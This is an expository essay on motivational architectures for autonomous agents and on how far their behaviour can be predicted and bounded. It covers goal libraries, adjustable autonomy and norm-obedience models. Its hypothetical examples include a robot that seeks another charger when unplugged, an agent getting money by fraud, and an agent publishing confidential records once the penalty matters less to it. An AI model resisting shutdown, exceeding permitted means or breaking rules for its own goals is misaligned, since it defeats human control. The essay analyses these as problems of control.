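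Zhang and colleagues tested ValuePlanner in ten scenarios, with five personas each starting once in good condition and once in poor condition. ValuePlanner scored 17.08 for total value, compared with 11.91 for D2A, an earlier agent that uses a language model to plan around its desires. It also used an average of 16.07 different types of action, compared with 10.10 for D2A. When an "achiever" persona started exhausted, it slept before pursuing its achievements.

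These figures are limited evidence about motivation, because Zhang and colleagues gave all the agents the same descriptions of the seven values. The experiment therefore compares ways of planning for those values. Without the critic, ValuePlanner scored only 12.42, barely more than D2A, and the rest of its lead came from four rounds of criticism. Its behaviour matched the assigned persona about as well as the other agents' did, scoring 0.80 against a range of 0.75 to 0.81. A language model calculated both the total value and the match, although 13 people who compared pairs of runs largely agreed with its judgements of value.

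Motivations written in words may not do the same job as the rover's. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) criticises D2A because its desires come from text prompts rather than from needs that persist. ValuePlanner does somewhat better because it tracks energy and hunger. But the weight it gives to stewardship stays the same however long the house has been dirty, whereas the rover's acquire-data motivation grows until the rover takes an image.

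Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, kept the numerical drives and used language models to write them. A person tells the robot what they want, and a model asks questions until the person is satisfied that it has understood. Other models divide the request into weighted "missions" and write a drive function for each. The drive falls to zero when the robot completes the mission. For a red apple that belongs on the right side of a table, the function is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the apple reaches 0.5.

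The robot runs on a control system called e-MDB. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) explains that goals in this system are states that reduce a drive, and that the robot discovers them itself. This goes beyond retrieving goals from a library. In the apple example, though, the robot has little left to discover, because the drive function already specifies where the apple should go. Luck would call that a goal supplied by the user. The robot's built-in drives, such as those for exploration, are closer to what Luck means by motivation.

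Writing the drives was harder for complicated requests. When the request was to stack cylinders by size, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues traced the failures mainly to ambiguity that remained after the conversation. They then gave the complete system a different task, in which the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four iterations, close to the practical minimum.

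## Can the behaviour of a motivated agent be predicted and bounded?

An agent that generates its own goals may do things nobody asked for, so the people around it have reason to want to predict what it will do. In d'Inverno and Luck's 2012 model, the agent's choice of action depends on its motivations and their current strengths, the goals it already holds, what it perceives, and the state of its environment. An observer who knew all of these, and the rule that combines them, could work out the agent's next action, but knowing only the goal is often not enough.

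Someone who knows only that the traveller wants to cross the river, for example, can't predict whether the traveller will use the bridge or swim. Also knowing that a wild animal is close behind and that the traveller can feel fear isn't enough, because the fear has to outweigh the discomfort of swimming at that moment. The fear also weakens once the traveller is safely across, so the same person might walk a long way to a bridge to get back.

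The traveller must also have noticed the animal. In the model, an agent perceives only part of what it could, and its motivations and goals help to determine which part. An observer who misjudges the agent's motivations can therefore wrongly predict both what the agent notices and how it responds.

Predicting several steps ahead also requires knowing how the motivations will change. In their 1995 specification, Luck and d'Inverno let motivations change with the environment but gave no rule for the change. They wrote that motivations follow "internal inaccessible rules", but didn't say who can't access them. The tyre-fitting robot's programmer can read its hunger, though someone watching from across the factory can't. Anyone with Coddington's map and thresholds can calculate when her Mars rover, which also had motivations, will next generate the goal of recharging. Access to the rules therefore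 depends on the agent and the observer, and having motivations doesn't by itself prevent it.

### When the outcome depends on another agent

Prediction is harder when the result depends on how another agent responds. d'Inverno and Luck argued in *Understanding Autonomous Interaction* (1996) that the effects of an interaction can't be guaranteed, and that an agent can't always recognise the intentions of others. They were criticising work based on speech act theory, which treats saying something as a kind of action. Planners built on that theory gave an utterance known effects on the listener's mind, but a speaker can discover those effects only by watching what the listener does. The listener can also misread the speaker's intentions, because people sometimes mean the opposite of what they say.

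The 1996 paper also claimed that an agent can know only about itself. By 2012, d'Inverno and Luck had softened this claim. They now held that an agent can know only itself with certainty, though it may know some things about others. The softer claim fits their theory better, since their social agents rely on models of one another.

They proposed that an agent should treat each interaction as an experiment:

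1. The agent chooses an action and predicts the result, which must include at least part of what it wants.
2. It acts and observes what happens.
3. It decides whether the observation is reliable enough to use.
4. It compares the observation with the prediction, and revises its model of the other agent if they don't match.

Suppose someone asks a stranger the time in a noisy room and gets no answer. The stranger may have refused, misunderstood or heard nothing, so the silence is weak evidence of unfriendliness. How much uncertainty an agent should tolerate depends on its motivations. A small error about a patient's details may be unacceptable if it could lead to the patient's death, while neighbours discussing the weather can tolerate a lot of error. d'Inverno and Luck acknowledged that revising the agent's model is important and complex, but they left open how the agent should do it.

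A person supervising a motivated machine could follow the same procedure. Their predictions would improve over time, but they would discover each mistake only after the machine had acted. That may be acceptable in conversation, but not when the machine does something irreversible.

d'Inverno and Luck did not think unpredictability was always a defect. In 2012 they welcomed it as a help to creativity, and gave the example of Pachet's music systems, which capture a musician's performance and play back a modified version. Nobody knows in advance which aspects of the music such a system will develop. They counted this as autonomous interaction, but they didn't identify any motivations in the software. Software without motivations can surprise its users, and the rover had motivations but was easy to predict, so unpredictability is a poor guide to whether an agent is autonomous in Luck's sense.

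### What a goal library rules out

People may be able to limit what an agent could do even if they can't predict exactly what it will do. The goal library is one such limit. If it doesn't contain the goal of robbing a bank, the agent will never have that goal, however greedy it is.

But a goal describes a result and leaves open how the agent achieves it. Suppose the library contains the goal of having £10,000. The agent could choose to rob a bank to achieve it, even if robbing a bank isn't a goal in the library. The main formal limit on means is that an agent's actions must be among its capabilities, a condition that Luck and d'Inverno included in 1995. This would prevent an agent that can only send emails from holding up a bank, but it might still be able to get the money by fraud.

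A goal is a set of features, so a designer can also make it more specific by adding features. The goal of being "on the far bank and dry" rules out swimming. However, the designer would have to anticipate every unacceptable side effect, and some restrictions would turn out to be mistakes, since a traveller who insists on staying dry may not escape the animal.

If an agent can add goals to its own library, the library no longer limits which goals can arise. D'Inverno and Luck suggested that an agent could find new goals by analogy. A greedy agent whose library includes the goal of withdrawing money from its own account might then add the goal of withdrawing money from someone else's. A designer could have a person approve each new goal, but the agent would then need regular supervision. ValuePlanner, which gets its goals from a language model, raises the same problem. Its planner screens out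 goals that the agent can't achieve, but it doesn't screen out feasible goals that are harmful.

### Can anyone control an autonomous agent from outside?

Other people can control what an agent does, even though they cannot give it a goal that counts as self-generated. Luck and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they wrote in 2003 that, on the strong view, it is "by definition impossible to control autonomy externally".

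Anyone who removes the tyre-fitting robot's power supply, for example, has almost complete control over it. Locking a door or taking away a tool would restrict it less. Luck and colleagues still call an agent autonomous when someone has incapacitated it, as in the example of Bill and the draught, although it then cannot control what it does.

Other people can also influence which goals an agent generates. Whoever controls an agent's food has some control over its hunger, and so over its goals. The agent is still autonomous by definition, because it generates those goals from its own motivations. Luck and colleagues seem to accept that external control is possible, since later in their 2003 chapter they call for ways to manipulate autonomous agents so that users have more control. They suggest coercing agents into certain decisions, or finding some equivalent of drugging or hypnosis.

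A motivated agent can still be difficult to control from outside. Suppose someone tries to stop the tyre-fitting robot by unplugging its usual charger. As its battery runs down, its hunger rises and it generates the goal of recharging, so it may find another charger. The designer included hunger to keep the robot working, but the same motivation makes it harder to stop in this way.

### Why a safety motivation may not be enough

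Luck and colleagues prefer the alternative of controlling an agent through the motivations its designer chooses. This has a different weakness, because motivations compete. Suppose a designer gives the tyre-fitting robot a motivation to avoid injuring people, and someone steps between the robot and its charger when its hunger is at 8 and its safety motivation is at 7. If the robot acts only on its strongest motivation, it keeps moving towards the charger despite the person in its way.

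The safety motivation has to stay weak when nobody is nearby and become stronger than all the others when someone approaches. If the designer fixed its strength above any level the others can reach, the robot would always act on safety under the same rule and would never fit a tyre.

This works only if the robot detects the person in time. Luck and colleagues acknowledge that internal control requires "more and better processing of environmental information". In their model, motivations also affect perception, so a designer has to make sure that a robot strongly motivated to recharge doesn't miss the person in front of it because it is attending to the charger.

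Coddington's second rover had a firmer limit, because its planner treated the battery threshold as a condition on every drive. A designer could similarly forbid the tyre-fitting robot to move while a sensor detects someone in its path. This rule would not be weighed against motivations such as hunger, but it would be only as reliable as the sensor.

Such a rule conflicts with d'Inverno and Luck's 1996 claim that autonomy allows "no artificially imposed rules of behaviour". Taken literally, this would mean that a robot with an automatic emergency stop could not be autonomous. But the definition of autonomy doesn't require the absence of all such rules, because a robot that can't drive into people can still generate its own goals of fitting tyres, recharging and resting.

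### Adjusting how much an agent decides

Designers who measure autonomy by independence, as Barber and Martin do, can also limit an agent by changing how many decisions it makes alone. A purchasing agent might start by following its user's orders, then decide jointly with the user, and eventually buy things on its own.

Luck and colleagues compare this approach, known as adjustable autonomy, to employment. An employer supervises new employees, expects them to ask for help when problems arise, and allows them more independence as trust grows. Users who let software make deals for them will similarly want guarantees that it won't lose money because it is faulty or inept.

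Adjustable autonomy can limit what an agent does without changing its motivations. A greedy purchasing agent might still generate the goal of buying a warehouse full of cheap umbrellas, but its user could refuse the purchase. The agent is still just as autonomous in Luck's sense, even though the user now makes the final decision.

The main difficulty is knowing when to adjust the agent's independence. Luck and colleagues ask whether someone should monitor its performance, and how often, or whether the agent should decide for itself when to seek help. A user who checks an agent's purchases once a week could miss several days of bad ones, and an agent that decides for itself may not realise that it needs help. An autonomous agent also gives up a decision only when doing so serves its motivations, so it would need a motivation that makes asking for help worthwhile. Luck and colleagues say Barber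 and Martin had offered some solutions but many issues remained open.

### When autonomy is dangerous or unnecessary

Luck and colleagues warn that autonomy in the strong sense can be very dangerous in military applications, such as controlling tanks or missiles. They call for extreme caution and extensive testing in any safety-critical use, and think other forms of control may often be better. The warning follows from their own account of autonomy, though they don't analyse a particular weapon or accident. They value autonomy because it lets agents respond flexibly to situations nobody planned for, but a missile's operators don't want the missile to find new goals in such situations.

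In *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and colleagues argue that many problems suited to agents don't require autonomous ones, and that independence from a user or designer can often be bad. A program that books meeting rooms, for instance, has no obvious need for motivations. This is a sensible limit on their theory. It means that designers should give an agent motivations only when they have a reason to.

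But leaving out motivations does not make an agent safe. Suppose a commander orders a missile to destroy radar stations and lets it choose which ones to attack. The missile is a server agent in Luck's sense because its goal came from the commander, though many people would call it autonomous. It could still attack a hospital by mistake, and it would have no basis for refusing a bad order.

### Deciding whether to obey a rule

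Another way to restrain agents is to give them rules and incentives to obey them. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno developed this approach for societies of agents that have different designers and may have conflicting interests. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* describes norms as a way to cope with these differences. *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* (2004) models how an agent decides whether to join a society, adopt its norms and obey them.

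A norm in this model specifies who must obey it, what goals they must achieve, who benefits, when it applies and what the exceptions are. It may also include rewards and punishments. An agent joins a society if the goals that membership would help are at least as important to it as the goals that its duties would hinder. Importance is a number that depends on the agent's motivations, so an agent that joined willingly may later want to leave. It may stay anyway because it has promised to do something, wants to return a favour, belongs to a group whose members help one another, or is under threat from another member.

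An agent that joins a society adopts its norms but decides separately whether to obey them. López y López and colleagues allow disobedience because a norm may conflict with the agent's own goals or with another norm, and because the agent may belong to several societies. López y López gives the example of a robot lawnmower with a norm to keep away from lakes. If it can avoid hitting a child only by veering towards a lake, it should break the norm.

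A designer could instead prevent agents from choosing plans that break norms. Luck and colleagues (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos et al., 2012) agreed that unconstrained agents may behave in undesirable ways, but criticised then-recent designs of this kind for interfering with the agent's reasoning and so restricting its autonomy more than the norms alone require.

When deciding whether to obey a norm, an agent considers which of its goals obedience would hinder, which goals the reward would help and which goals the punishment would hinder. Suppose an agent wants to publish records from a private database. A norm requires it to keep them confidential, and the punishment for publishing is losing access to the database. If publishing has an importance of 6 and keeping access has an importance of 8, an agent that wants to avoid the greater loss obeys. Near the end of its project, the importance of access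 might fall to 3, and the same agent would publish even though the norm and the punishment had not changed.

The agent then updates its goals:

goals′ = (goals ∪ N) \ (H ∪ R ∪ P)

Here N contains the goals required by the norms the agent has decided to obey, and H contains its existing goals that conflict with them. R contains the goals it expects rewards to achieve, so it no longer needs to pursue them. P contains the goals it expects to lose through punishment for rejecting norms.

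López y López and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that other agents always deliver the rewards and punishments. If a reward never arrives, an agent that follows this formula has dropped a goal that nobody will achieve for it. The assumption also makes punishment more effective than it may be in practice. If the agent in the example had only a 50% chance of losing access, and took this into account, its expected loss would fall from 8 to 4 and it would publish. The model also requires an agent to accept its punishment, whereas a real motivated agent might well break a norm and then try to escape the consequences.

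### What happens when some agents disobey

*Constraining autonomy through norms* (Luck, d'Inverno and López y López, 2002) proposed strategies for deciding whether to obey a norm and simulated their effects on agents and societies. Agents with different strategies can respond very differently to the same norm. For example, an agent that obeys only to avoid punishment ignores a norm whose punishment doesn't affect its goals, even if obeying would have no downside.

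López y López ran experiments with agents that always obeyed norms, agents that never did, and selfish agents that obeyed only when the rewards or punishments made it worthwhile. Each test lasted 500 steps, and the share of norms that conflicted with the agents' goals varied from none to all. When every agent in a society used the same strategy, agents that always obeyed achieved the most of their goals, followed by selfish agents and then agents that never obeyed.

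In mixed societies, however, agents that never obeyed achieved more of their goals than the agents around them, because they benefited from the others' obedience without contributing. This happened even though the simulation applied every punishment. But López y López generated the punishments at random, so they would often not have affected the goals an agent was pursuing at the time. To choose more effective punishments, the people who write the norms would need to know what the agents want.
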